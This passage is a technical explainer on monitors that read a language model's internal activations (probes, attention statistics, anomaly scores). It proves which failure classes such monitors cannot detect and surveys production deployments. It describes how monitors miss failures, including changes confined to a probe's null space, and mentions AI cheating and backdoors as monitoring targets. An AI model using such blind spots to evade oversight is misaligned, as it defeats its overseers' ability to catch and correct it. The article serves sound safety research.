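# Which model failures a monitor of internal activity cannot detect in principle

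## What these monitors read, and what it means to miss a failure in principle

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes millions of intermediate numbers that users never see and the software normally discards. An internals-based monitor is a rule that reads some of those numbers while the model runs, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers want such monitors to flag runs that are going wrong, such as when the model helps a user with a cyberattack or gives an answer that the supplied documents do not support.

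*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists internal activity as one of the things a monitor can read, along with the model's written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. The methods are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. Every monitor misses some failures. Some misses result from how the monitor is tuned, but others follow from the choice of what it reads, and an engineer can identify those by reasoning before any failure has occurred.

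### One token through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". A lookup table maps this token to a list of numbers called its embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector's value after a given layer is also called a "hidden state" or "activation".

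A layer does two things to the stream. The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions. Attention runs in parallel units called heads; Qwen3-8B, another open model, has 32 of them in each of its 36 layers. In each head the current token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every token $j$ up to and including the current one has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. In lightly adapted notation from Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, one head computes

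$$s_{ij} = \tau\, q_i^{\top} k_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query and key match, and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. The attention weights $p_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and the output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors with those weights. Each weight determines only how much a token contributes to the output. If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on "France", we can't tell from that number alone what the head copies from that token, because that depends on the token's value vector.

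The second step is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at this position without using the vectors at other positions. The layer adds the results of both steps to the residual stream, which is then the input to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.92 for "Paris" and small amounts for everything else. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, using a random number generator outside the network. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

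Monitors read different parts of this process. Attention statistics use the weights $p_{ij}$. Trained probes use the residual stream, often at a single layer. Activation anomaly scores compare the residual stream, or its change from one layer to the next, with a record of normal runs. None of these monitors reads the random draw that selects the next token. The network receives the result of that draw only when the chosen token is fed back as input.

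### Three families of monitor

An attention statistic summarizes a head's weights in a few numbers, such as the largest weight, the entropy (how evenly the weights spread out) or the total weight on the prompt. The best-known example is from *Lookback Lens* (2024). For each head, it calculates the average weight per token of the supplied context and the average weight per token of the answer so far, then divides the first by their sum. If ten context tokens hold 0.6 of the attention and four answer tokens hold 0.4, the averages are 0.06 and 0.10 and the ratio is 0.375. A simple classifier then combines the ratios from all heads and layers, averaged over a stretch of text. *LEMON* (2026) explains that a low ratio means the model was attending mostly to its own answer, which is a sign of possible hallucination. In a current use of such statistics by Volodichev and colleagues, a small model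 rereads a context together with another model's finished answer, and a detector judges from the small model's internals whether the context supports the answer. Adding attention features to the detector significantly improved its accuracy in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and model size, and never significantly reduced it.

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. The baseline probe in Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025) multiplies each entry of a hidden vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum $w^{\top}h + b$ into a probability. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed $h$, and the large laboratories have adopted it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026)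 reports that its findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, ahead of a language-model reviewer. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), calls its trial on production traffic a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real exchanges without acting on them. Taylor's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) judges that more elaborate ways of reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

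An activation anomaly score needs no examples of failure. Its builder records activations on runs known to be sound, then measures how far a new run's activations lie from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the vector at the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next. It divides each dimension's deviation from normal by that dimension's usual spread, combines the layers into one score, and has the model abstain when the score exceeds a threshold. One of its uses is to catch backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour. Both are research methods, and none of the three laboratories'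 accounts above describes such a score in production.

### Measuring a monitor

The measured quantity is what the monitor reads, for example the hidden vector at layer 20 on the last token, and the monitor has no access to anything else. The readout is the function that turns the measured quantity into a score. Tillman and Mossing's probes show how much the choice of measured quantity matters. Some read the vector at the last token. Others read a max-pooled vector, which keeps only the highest value of each entry across all tokens, so the classifier never receives the position of that peak or the number of times it occurred.

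A failure class is a set of failing runs that share a cause, such as answers that rely on an outdated document in the prompt. The class must be defined without reference to the monitor. If "runs that the probe misses" counted as a class, every imperfect monitor would have a blind spot, and saying that a monitor has one would mean only that it is imperfect.

The detection rate is the share of failing runs the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound runs it flags. The invented counts below are for one monitor at three thresholds, on 1,000 sound runs and 100 runs from each of two failure classes.

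| Alarm above | Sound runs flagged (of 1,000) | Class A failures flagged (of 100) | Class B failures flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 55 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 80 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 97 | 30 |

At the middle threshold, the false alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is 80% for class A and 5% for class B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the detection rate for class B to 30%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 30%. For class B, the monitor therefore does no better than flagging runs at random. It is fairly good at detecting class A, but pooling the two classes could make it look mediocre overall, with 85 of 200 failures caught.

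Because failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If one run in 10,000 is a class A failure, then in a million runs the middle threshold catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises about 50,000 false alarms. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when they chose thresholds for Gemini.

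AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failing run scores higher than a random sound run, with ties counting half. Suppose three failing runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four sound runs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The failing run scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Chance level is 0.5, which is the value for class B in the table.

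The same measure gives some idea of how much reading internals helps. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the activations from the original run. Others used activations from a replay of the conversation after the researchers had paraphrased it, reformatted it or put it behind a new system prompt. Monitors using the original activations did better in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best replay. The benefit was notably larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. Access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee a large advantage, and the advantage depends on which failures the monitor is meant to detect.

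### Practical misses and coverage gaps

A practical miss is a failure that a monitor overlooks but could catch with a better threshold, more data or better training. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that takes a learned weighted average over all tokens. (They call it an attention probe, but it reads hidden vectors, not the model's own attention weights.) After training on short prompts, it missed about 10% of short cyberattack requests and 87.88% of such requests placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. After training on long prompts, the same kind of probe missed only 1.34% of the requests in long prompts, though its false alarm rate on long ordinary traffic rose from zero to 1.17%. Another probe, which takes the highest average within a window of ten tokens, missed 3.03% without any training on long prompts. These results show that the hidden vectors contained the evidence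 that the first probe missed.

A coverage gap is a class of failures that a monitor provably cannot distinguish from sound runs, under stated assumptions. There are three kinds of coverage gap, and they need different remedies.

An information gap exists when the measured quantity has the same distribution in failing and sound runs. A kitchen scale, for example, cannot distinguish a kilogram of salt from a kilogram of sugar, however precise the scale or skilled the cook reading it. The gap can be closed only by measuring something else.

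In a readout gap, the measured quantity differs but the readout does not use the difference. Similarly, a ticket inspector who checks only the date will accept a ticket for the wrong route, even though the route is printed on it. A new readout rule is enough to close this kind of gap, with no new measurement. Which kind of gap a monitor has depends on what the system stores. If it stores only a max-pooled vector, no new rule can recover the order of the peaks. If it stores the vectors for all tokens and pools them afterwards, an engineer can replace the pooling.

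In a computational gap, a difference exists but no efficient procedure can find it. Suppose a postal clerk has the full encrypted text of two letters, one containing a birthday greeting and the other a threat. Without the key, working out which letter contains the threat could take longer than the age of the universe. Claims that no efficient procedure exists usually rest on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

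In all three cases, the gap is specific to a monitor, a failure class and a set of assumptions, so a claim that a failure is "undetectable" is incomplete unless it names the monitor. For example, suppose a monitor reads the model's activations once, just before the next token is randomly drawn, and the failure is an unlucky draw. Two runs can have identical activations up to that point and then sample different tokens, so this monitor has an information gap. A monitor that reads again one token later may have no gap, because the unlucky token is now part of the input.

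*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also defines missed failures relative to the monitors in use. It calls a failure "evaluation-blind" if every measurement in the deployed set stays within its acceptable range. People can still discover such a failure by adding a new monitor, seeing the harm it causes, or auditing the outputs. This definition is broader than a coverage gap because it takes the current ranges as given, so it also includes failures that a stricter threshold would have caught.

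### Why testing alone does not settle the matter

A test set contains only failures that someone thought of or happened to find, so it can't show how often a monitor misses other kinds. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent test failures, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, but only for failures drawn in the same way as those 300. For a class of failures absent from the set, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

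OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets as a way to measure "known risks". AISI used manually identified examples to estimate how often a monitor misses cheating by AI models. It warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so it presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Miss rates are no easier to measure on live traffic, because they require a count of all the failures, including those that no one noticed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI admits it cannot yet measure such rates with confidence on open-ended real traffic for a monitor that reads reasoning and tool use.

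Bad test results are inconclusive too. An engineer who saw only the 87.88% figure for long prompts could easily have concluded, wrongly, that hidden vectors hold no trace of an attack in a long document. Showing that no readout of the measured quantity could do better requires an argument about the quantity itself.

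## Proving that a monitor cannot see a class of failures

If two runs have the same measured quantity $Z$, every readout $f$ gives them the same score, $f(Z)$, so tuning the readout cannot separate them.

The same reasoning works for whole classes of runs. Write $F=1$ for a run in the failure class and $F=0$ for a sound run, and suppose that $Z$ has the same distribution in both. The monitor raises an alarm when $f(Z)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which happens exactly when $Z$ falls in some set $A_t$. Identical distributions give every set the same probability, so

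$$P(f(Z)>t \mid F=1)=P(Z\in A_t\mid F=1)=P(Z\in A_t\mid F=0)=P(f(Z)>t\mid F=0).$$

The first expression is the detection rate and the last is the false alarm rate. They are equal at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. The proof holds for any $f$, so changing $f$ and the sets $A_t$ with more training data or a larger classifier wouldn't help. Adding random noise to the score doesn't help either, because it is equivalent to choosing a noise-free readout at random.

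Proving a coverage gap requires a claim about the distributions of $Z$ in failing and sound runs. A single pair of runs with the same $Z$, one failing and one sound, shows only that the monitor can't be right about both. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) makes this point about an assistant that serves several customers and may reveal one customer's details to another. Any single reply that leaks a stranger's address could also have come from a system that leaks nothing. But leaking systems may still produce different replies on average, in which case a monitor can catch some of the leaks.

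### Processing cannot add information

Information theory has a general version of this argument, the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. In our case the source is $F$, the signal is $Z$ and the processed signal is the score $S=f(Z)$. They form a chain $F \to Z \to S$, meaning that for someone who already knows $Z$, the score adds nothing about $F$. The inequality is then

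$$I(F;S)\le I(F;Z).$$

The mutual information $I(F;Z)$ measures how much learning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $F$ on average. It is zero exactly when $Z$ has the same distribution in failing and sound runs, which is the definition of an information gap. The score must then contain no information about $F$ either.

The inequality applies only if the chain holds. The chain breaks if the score also depends on something the engineer left out of $Z$, such as the length of the prompt or the user's earlier conversations. Anyone using the inequality therefore first needs a complete list of what the monitor reads.

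One of Xu's experiments illustrates the inequality using language models as monitors that read text. Each monitor received one request and one reply, constructed so that the value in the reply gave no clue whether it belonged to the customer or to someone else. A good way to detect a leak of another customer's data is to run the request again with the other customers' data changed and see whether the reply changes. When the monitors had to predict this second run and apply the comparison rule to it, their balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of runs without leaks that they let through) was 50.4%, where chance is 50%. Their predicted reply matched the true one 1.2% of the time. Their accuracy was 90.0% when they received the rule and a real second run, which contained information they could not derive from the first.

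### When the measured quantity differs a little

Exact equality is a strong condition, and a nearly equal distribution should still make a monitor nearly useless. Total variation distance makes this precise. If $P_1$ is the distribution of $Z$ in failing runs and $P_0$ its distribution in sound runs, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A\,\bigl|P_1(A)-P_0(A)\bigr|.$$

The alarm set $A_t$ is one of the sets over which this maximum runs. The detection rate $P_1(A_t)$ can therefore exceed the false alarm rate $P_0(A_t)$ by at most TV:

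$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\min(\text{false alarm rate}+\mathrm{TV},\;1).$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to limit the success of privacy attacks on image generators.

To get a bound on AUROC, plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate $x$ for every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and the curve can't rise above $\min(x+\mathrm{TV},1)$. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) works out the area under that ceiling:

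$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{AUROC}&\le\int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}}(x+\mathrm{TV})\,dx+\int_{1-\mathrm{TV}}^1 1\,dx\\
&=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})^2+\mathrm{TV}(1-\mathrm{TV})+\mathrm{TV}\\
&=\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.
\end{aligned}$$

For TV = 0.2 the three terms in the second line are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.20, so AUROC is at most 0.68. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detects at most 21% of the failures. Other values of TV give these ceilings:

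| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |

If one run in 10,000 fails, as in the earlier example, the best possible monitor at TV = 0.2 and a 1% false alarm rate raises about 10,000 false alarms for every 21 failures it catches.

Most monitors will do worse than the ceiling. To reach an AUROC of 0.68 at TV = 0.2, a fifth of the failing runs must have values of $Z$ that never occur in sound runs, a fifth of the sound runs must have values that never occur in failing runs, and the remaining runs of both kinds must have the same distribution of $Z$. Suppose $Z$ is a single number that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in sound runs and 0.507 in failing runs. TV is still 0.2, but the best AUROC is 0.64, and the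 best detection rate at 1% false alarms is only 3.4%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, which overstates what a detector can achieve in a case like this one.

More important for monitoring, the same paper points out that the distance between the two distributions grows when a detector sees several independent samples from the same source. Suppose a fifth of failing runs carry a mark that no sound run has, and the others look sound. TV is then 0.2 for one run, but $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, for a batch of ten independent runs that all fail or are all sound. A proof that TV is small for a single run is therefore weak evidence that a monitor pooling a user's whole history would miss the failures. If TV is exactly zero for one run, it stays zero for any number of independent runs, but comparing related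 runs can still provide evidence, as the replay experiment showed.

### Changes that leave the measured quantity fixed

An engineer still has to show that TV is zero or small, and can do so in three main ways. One is to find a change $T$ that turns any sound run $r$ into a failing run $T(r)$ without changing the measured quantity, so that $Z(T(r))=Z(r)$. If the failure class consists of sound runs altered in this way, $Z$ has the same distribution in both classes.

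A linear probe's score depends on the hidden vector $h$ only through $w^\top h$, so adding any vector $\delta$ with $w^\top\delta=0$ leaves the score unchanged. These vectors make up the probe's null space, and the probe would miss a failure that changes $h$ only by one of them. When $h$ has 4,096 entries, the null space of one probe has 4,095 dimensions, and even 100 probes on the same vector leave at least 3,996. This is a readout gap if the system keeps $h$ and an information gap if it keeps only the scores.

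The argument rests on these premises:

- The change really causes the failure, and real inputs can produce it. Many directions in the null space may have no effect on behaviour, or may never occur.
- The change leaves everything the monitor reads as it was, at every layer and every token position.
- The failures arise from the same mix of runs as the sound runs in the comparison. If the change happens mostly in long conversations, a monitor may do better than chance just by picking up signs of length.

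In a transformer, the second premise is the most fragile. Suppose a probe reads only the first entry of a two-entry hidden vector. If a sound run has $h=(3,1)$ and a failing run has $h'=(3,5)$, the probe's score is 3 in both cases. But if the next layer adds to the first entry any amount by which the second exceeds 4, the vectors become $(3,1)$ and $(4,5)$, and the same probe separates them when applied one layer later. Attention also carries changes into later readings. A changed value vector doesn't affect the weights of the head that uses it, but it alters the head's output, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that contains that output. Later tokens also attend to earlier ones, so a change at token 50 can affect the vectors at token 51 and after. An invariance proof must therefore account for the change's effect on every later reading, unless the monitor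 stops reading before the change spreads.

For a monitor that reads whole vectors, a theorem almost rules this method out. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which roughly means it is very smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero, so the second case holds. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in that set, and they show that ordinary gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

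The text so far determines the final vector, and by this theorem the final vector determines the text. TV between failing and sound runs is therefore the same for the vectors as for the texts. If the text alone settles whether a run is failing, the final vector has no information gap, and any gap must come from the readout or from the amount of computation needed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token, so the output reveals almost as much about the text as the final vector does.

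These results assume exact real numbers, but computers round. A vector of 4,096 entries at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so possible prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber possible vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues note that coarser rounding (quantization) can also create such collisions, as can giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Even without collisions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the difference between two vectors is large or easy to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the remaining difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, which is the source of computational gaps.

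### Causal graphs with no open path

A second kind of proof doesn't require knowing what the vectors contain. The engineer draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and applies a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable, provided that nobody has selected the runs by that variable or by anything it affects. Holding any other variable on the path fixed also blocks it. If every path between the failure and the measured quantity is blocked, the two are independent.

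Suppose that a faulty random number generator occasionally returns an extreme value, and the software then picks a very unlikely token. The monitor reads the activations just before the draw. The only path between the fault and the activations is

$$\text{fault}\to\text{random number}\to\text{token}\leftarrow\text{probabilities}\leftarrow\text{activations}.$$

In the causal graph, the fault and the activations both have arrows into the token, so the path between them is blocked. The activations therefore have the same distribution in runs with and without the fault, and they give a monitor no information about whether the fault occurred.

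Every arrow missing from the graph is an assumption. For example, an overloaded server might both trigger the fault and change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly alters the activations. The fault and the activations would then share a cause, which opens a path between them. Engineers can check some of these assumptions by reading the serving code, which is easier than interpreting activations.

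As with the unlucky draw in the previous section, the monitor may be able to detect the fault one token later, because the graph has an open path from the fault to the random number, then to the token, and then to the next activations.

Selecting runs by their output can also invalidate the proof. Suppose the engineer examines only runs with strange outputs, which come either from a fault or from a model that spread its probabilities widely. Among these runs, activations that indicate a narrow distribution point to a fault. The monitor then appears to detect faults from activations that came before them, although it could not do so on ordinary traffic.

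The definition of the failure class matters just as much. If the class is "wrong tokens" rather than "generator faults", the activations affect the chance of failure through the token probabilities. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.92 is wrong in 8% of draws, and one that gives it 0.5 is wrong in half of them, so a monitor can flag the second kind of run with some success. A monitor can't use the activations before the draw to tell failures from successes only when the runs have the same probabilities, because chance alone then determines which ones fail.

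D-separation proves independence when every path in the graph is blocked. Finding an open path doesn't prove that a usable signal exists, because effects along the path may be weak or may cancel out.

### Identical inputs

The third method gives the broadest result. A network computes its activations from its weights and its input tokens, so if two situations deliver the same tokens to the same model, every attention weight and hidden vector has the same distribution in both, at all layers. One proof therefore shows that attention statistics, probes and anomaly scores cannot distinguish the two situations.

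Suppose a user asks when a pharmacy closes, and the supplied document lists six o'clock. The model answers "six o'clock" whether the document is current or the pharmacy changed its hours last week. The answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second, but the model's internal activity cannot differ between them, because the model received no information about the change.

This holds only if the inputs match in full, including the hidden system prompt, any timestamp and any tool results, and occur equally often in both classes. Real outdated documents tend to carry older dates or mention discontinued products, so a monitor could do better than chance on outdated documents in general, even though it cannot in the pharmacy case. The engineer can either narrow the failure class to matched inputs or accept a bound with a small TV distance.

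This proof most often fails because of later tokens. If the user writes back that the door was locked at half past five, the two cases now have different inputs, and a monitor that is still reading may be able to tell them apart. Agents that call tools and read the results receive new input constantly. The proof applies only until the inputs differ, which may come too late to prevent harm.

Making inputs match by eye is risky, as Xu found when building the leak benchmark, which covers 40 kinds of personal detail, such as a delivery address. In an early version, the customer's and the stranger's values were written by hand, and two leading language models checked all 40 kinds and approved them. A count then showed that the stranger's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that had an order, so a monitor could have beaten chance without any evidence of a leak. This invalidated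 three of Xu's findings. In the repaired version, each detail has a pool of four interchangeable values. The software draws two and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to the stranger, with equal probability either way. The stated value therefore has the same distribution whether it is the customer's or the stranger's, so TV is exactly zero.

That proof covers monitors that read the request and the reply. It doesn't automatically cover a monitor that reads the assistant's activations, which could depend on the other customer's data.

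### Why failed detectors prove little

One working detector is enough to refute an information gap. In the invented table of the previous section, the monitor caught 80% of class A at a 5% false alarm rate, so TV for that class is at least 0.75, give or take sampling error. An AUROC gives a lower bound too, if we solve the earlier formula for TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}.$$

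An AUROC of 0.92 means that TV is at least 0.6. The detector must achieve this on new data, and the failing and sound runs must not differ in some irrelevant way. If all the failing examples came from one website and all the sound ones from another, the detector may have learned to recognize the website. Even if the detector meets both conditions, the monitor in use may still have a readout gap, because the monitor may not use the signal that the detector found.

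A detector's failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one readout, trained in one way, did not work. Xu tested nine language models as monitors on leaks with a known TV. At TV = 0, all nine were at chance, which is the best any monitor can do. At TV = 1, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the nine models averaged a balanced accuracy of only 60.9%. Like the probe that missed attacks in long prompts, they failed to use evidence that was available. In a further test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but they stayed at chance where TV was 0.

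Xu also divides a monitor's shortfall into parts. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of monitors that someone can build with the knowledge they have, and $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}$ the largest margin of detection rate over false alarm rate that any of them achieves. With BA for balanced accuracy,

$$1-\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})+\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal{H}})+\bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}-\mathrm{BA}\bigr).$$

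The first term is the loss that no monitor can avoid, the second is the loss from missing knowledge, and the third is the loss from using available knowledge badly. In one of Xu's control conditions, the stranger's value was always one particular member of the usual pool. TV was 1, since anyone who knew which member it was could catch every leak. A monitor with only general knowledge of what addresses look like could do no better than chance, so its entire shortfall was in the second term. A long series of probes could fail for the same reason.

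Measuring TV directly takes far too many runs unless we assume something about the activations. Xu quotes the number of samples needed to tell whether two unknown distributions over $m$ possible outcomes are equal or at least a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. For large $m$, this number grows as $m^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$. Even if we keep only the sign of each entry in a vector of 4,096 numbers, there are $2^{4096}$ outcomes, and the test needs on the order of $10^{822}$ runs. Real activations are far more regular than the worst case, and a test that assumes some regularity needs far fewer runs. But its result then depends on that assumption, just as a proof depends on its premises. Experiments are still useful for trying to refute the premises of a proposed gap.

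### Precedents in engineering

Observability is the central idea in control theory for determining what a set of measurements can't reveal about a system. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines it for systems whose internal state changes by linear rules. One of the paper's examples is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, chosen so that they balance. An outside voltage can change the sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge. The current at the terminals depends only on the difference between the two, so measuring it for any length of time can't reveal the sum.

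In the modern notation of Lall's *Kalman canonical form*, a system without outside input follows $x(t+1)=Ax(t)$, and the instrument reads $y(t)=Cx(t)$. The unobservable states are the vectors that all of the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ send to zero, where $n$ is the number of entries in $x$. Suppose $x$ has two entries and the instrument reads the first, so $C=(1\;\;0)$. If $A$ leaves both entries unchanged, the second never affects the reading. If $A$ adds the second entry to the first at each step, then $CA=(1\;\;1)$, and the second entry affects the reading one step later. For linear systems, this calculation determines exactly whether a change that the instrument misses at first will affect a later reading.

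In *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995) study machines that change state through separate events, only some of which are logged. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, the log is always enough to establish that it happened. It is not diagnosable if a history with the fault and one without it can continue indefinitely and produce the same log. For example, a jammed valve is not diagnosable if the controller logs only its commands to the valve and not the flow of water.

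In runtime verification, software checks a program as it runs, so it has to judge a property from a finite record. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) credits Pnueli and Zaks with the first formal definition of monitorability. In the version Bauer uses, a property is monitorable if every finite record $u$ has some finite continuation $v$ after which the verdict is certain, whatever happens next. "The system never enters a bad state" is monitorable because one bad state settles it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not monitorable, since an answer might always come later.

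Work in all three fields starts with the question of which different histories leave the same record, and that question applies unchanged to neural networks. Diagnosability adds the question of how late a failure is detected, which matters because a monitor that is ten tokens late may be fine for a summary but useless for a bank transfer. Monitorability is a reason to define failure classes carefully, because we can confirm from a finite log that an agent did not correct its mistake within ten steps, but not that it never will.

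The calculations carry over less well. Kalman's test requires fixed linear rules, but in a transformer the effect of a small change depends on the rest of the vector, so a direction hidden in one run may be visible in another. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind. The method of Sampath and colleagues needs a model of the machine that lists every event, including faults. A language model's developer knows all its weights but usually has no formula for which internal states count as failures.

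*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies observability to language models. It finds that someone who sees only the output text can generally work out the state of a model without a system prompt, but not the state of a model with one, because different internal histories can then produce the same words. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which assumes that the final vector is measured and that the system prompt is part of the input. A monitor inside the model can therefore have access to a hidden instruction that a reader of the output can't recover.

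## Sorting failures by where they arise and what trace they leave

Each proof in the previous section starts from a failure class with a known cause. Most published taxonomies sort failures by what is wrong with the output or by the harm that follows, and we can't determine from either which monitor would catch a failure.

Suppose an assistant books a dental appointment for the wrong Tuesday. In terms of content this is a factual error, and the harm is a missed appointment. It could have come about in at least five ways:

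- The model misread the user's message.
- The model gave the right date a probability of 98%, but the random draw selected another.
- The clinic's calendar, which the model had read, was out of date.
- The model wrote the right date, and a program that converts dates between formats changed it.
- A second assistant moved the appointment a minute later.

The patient misses the appointment in all five cases. A probe might detect the misreading, but none could detect that the calendar was out of date.

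Sorting failures by type of bug helps a developer find the bug, but it too leaves open whether a monitor would have flagged the bad outputs. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) sorts 555 real faults by software component, symptom and root cause. Just over half are specific to attention, and the largest group of these concerns the mask, which controls the tokens that a head may use. In one example, a model reused stored keys and values without updating the positions of new tokens, which silently corrupted its attention weights. A monitor of those weights would have read values changed by the fault, though it might not have flagged them.

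Two recent taxonomies of hallucinations (false statements by a model) sort errors by what could detect them.

### DECK: consistency and confidence

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by consistency and confidence. Consistency is whether the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A threshold on each measure divides the wrong answers into four cells, whose initials spell DECK.

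| Cell | Repeated answers | Token probability | Scorers that should detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different wrong answers | High | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Same wrong answer | High | Judge only |
| Confabulation | Different wrong answers | Low | All three |
| Knotted | Same wrong answer | Low | Token probability, judge |

A consistency scorer compares several sampled answers (five in these experiments), while a token-probability scorer uses the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The judge is a language model that assesses whether the answer is true. It can catch an entrenched error only if it doesn't share the misconception, so Chauhan recommends an independently trained judge.

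Chauhan calls the token-probability scorers "white-box", a term that often means access to a model's weights or activations. None of the 15 scorers in the main experiments uses the residual stream or the attention weights, so no prediction about probes, attention statistics or anomaly scores follows directly from the table.

In one worked example, Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 205 wrong. The best consistency scorer flagged 142 of the wrong answers, and the best token-probability scorer flagged 147. Both flagged 119 errors, which are classed as Confabulation. Only the consistency scorer flagged the 23 in Drift, and only the token-probability scorer flagged the 28 in Knotted. Neither flagged the remaining 35, which are classed as Entrenched.

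These gaps exist partly by definition. Chauhan sets the cell boundaries at the scorers' alarm thresholds, so the consistency scorer that defines the cells can't flag a Knotted or an Entrenched error. This breaks the rule that a failure class must not depend on the monitor. Chauhan acknowledges that comparisons between consistency and token probability are circular, and relies on two other tests, run on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash with four question-answering datasets.

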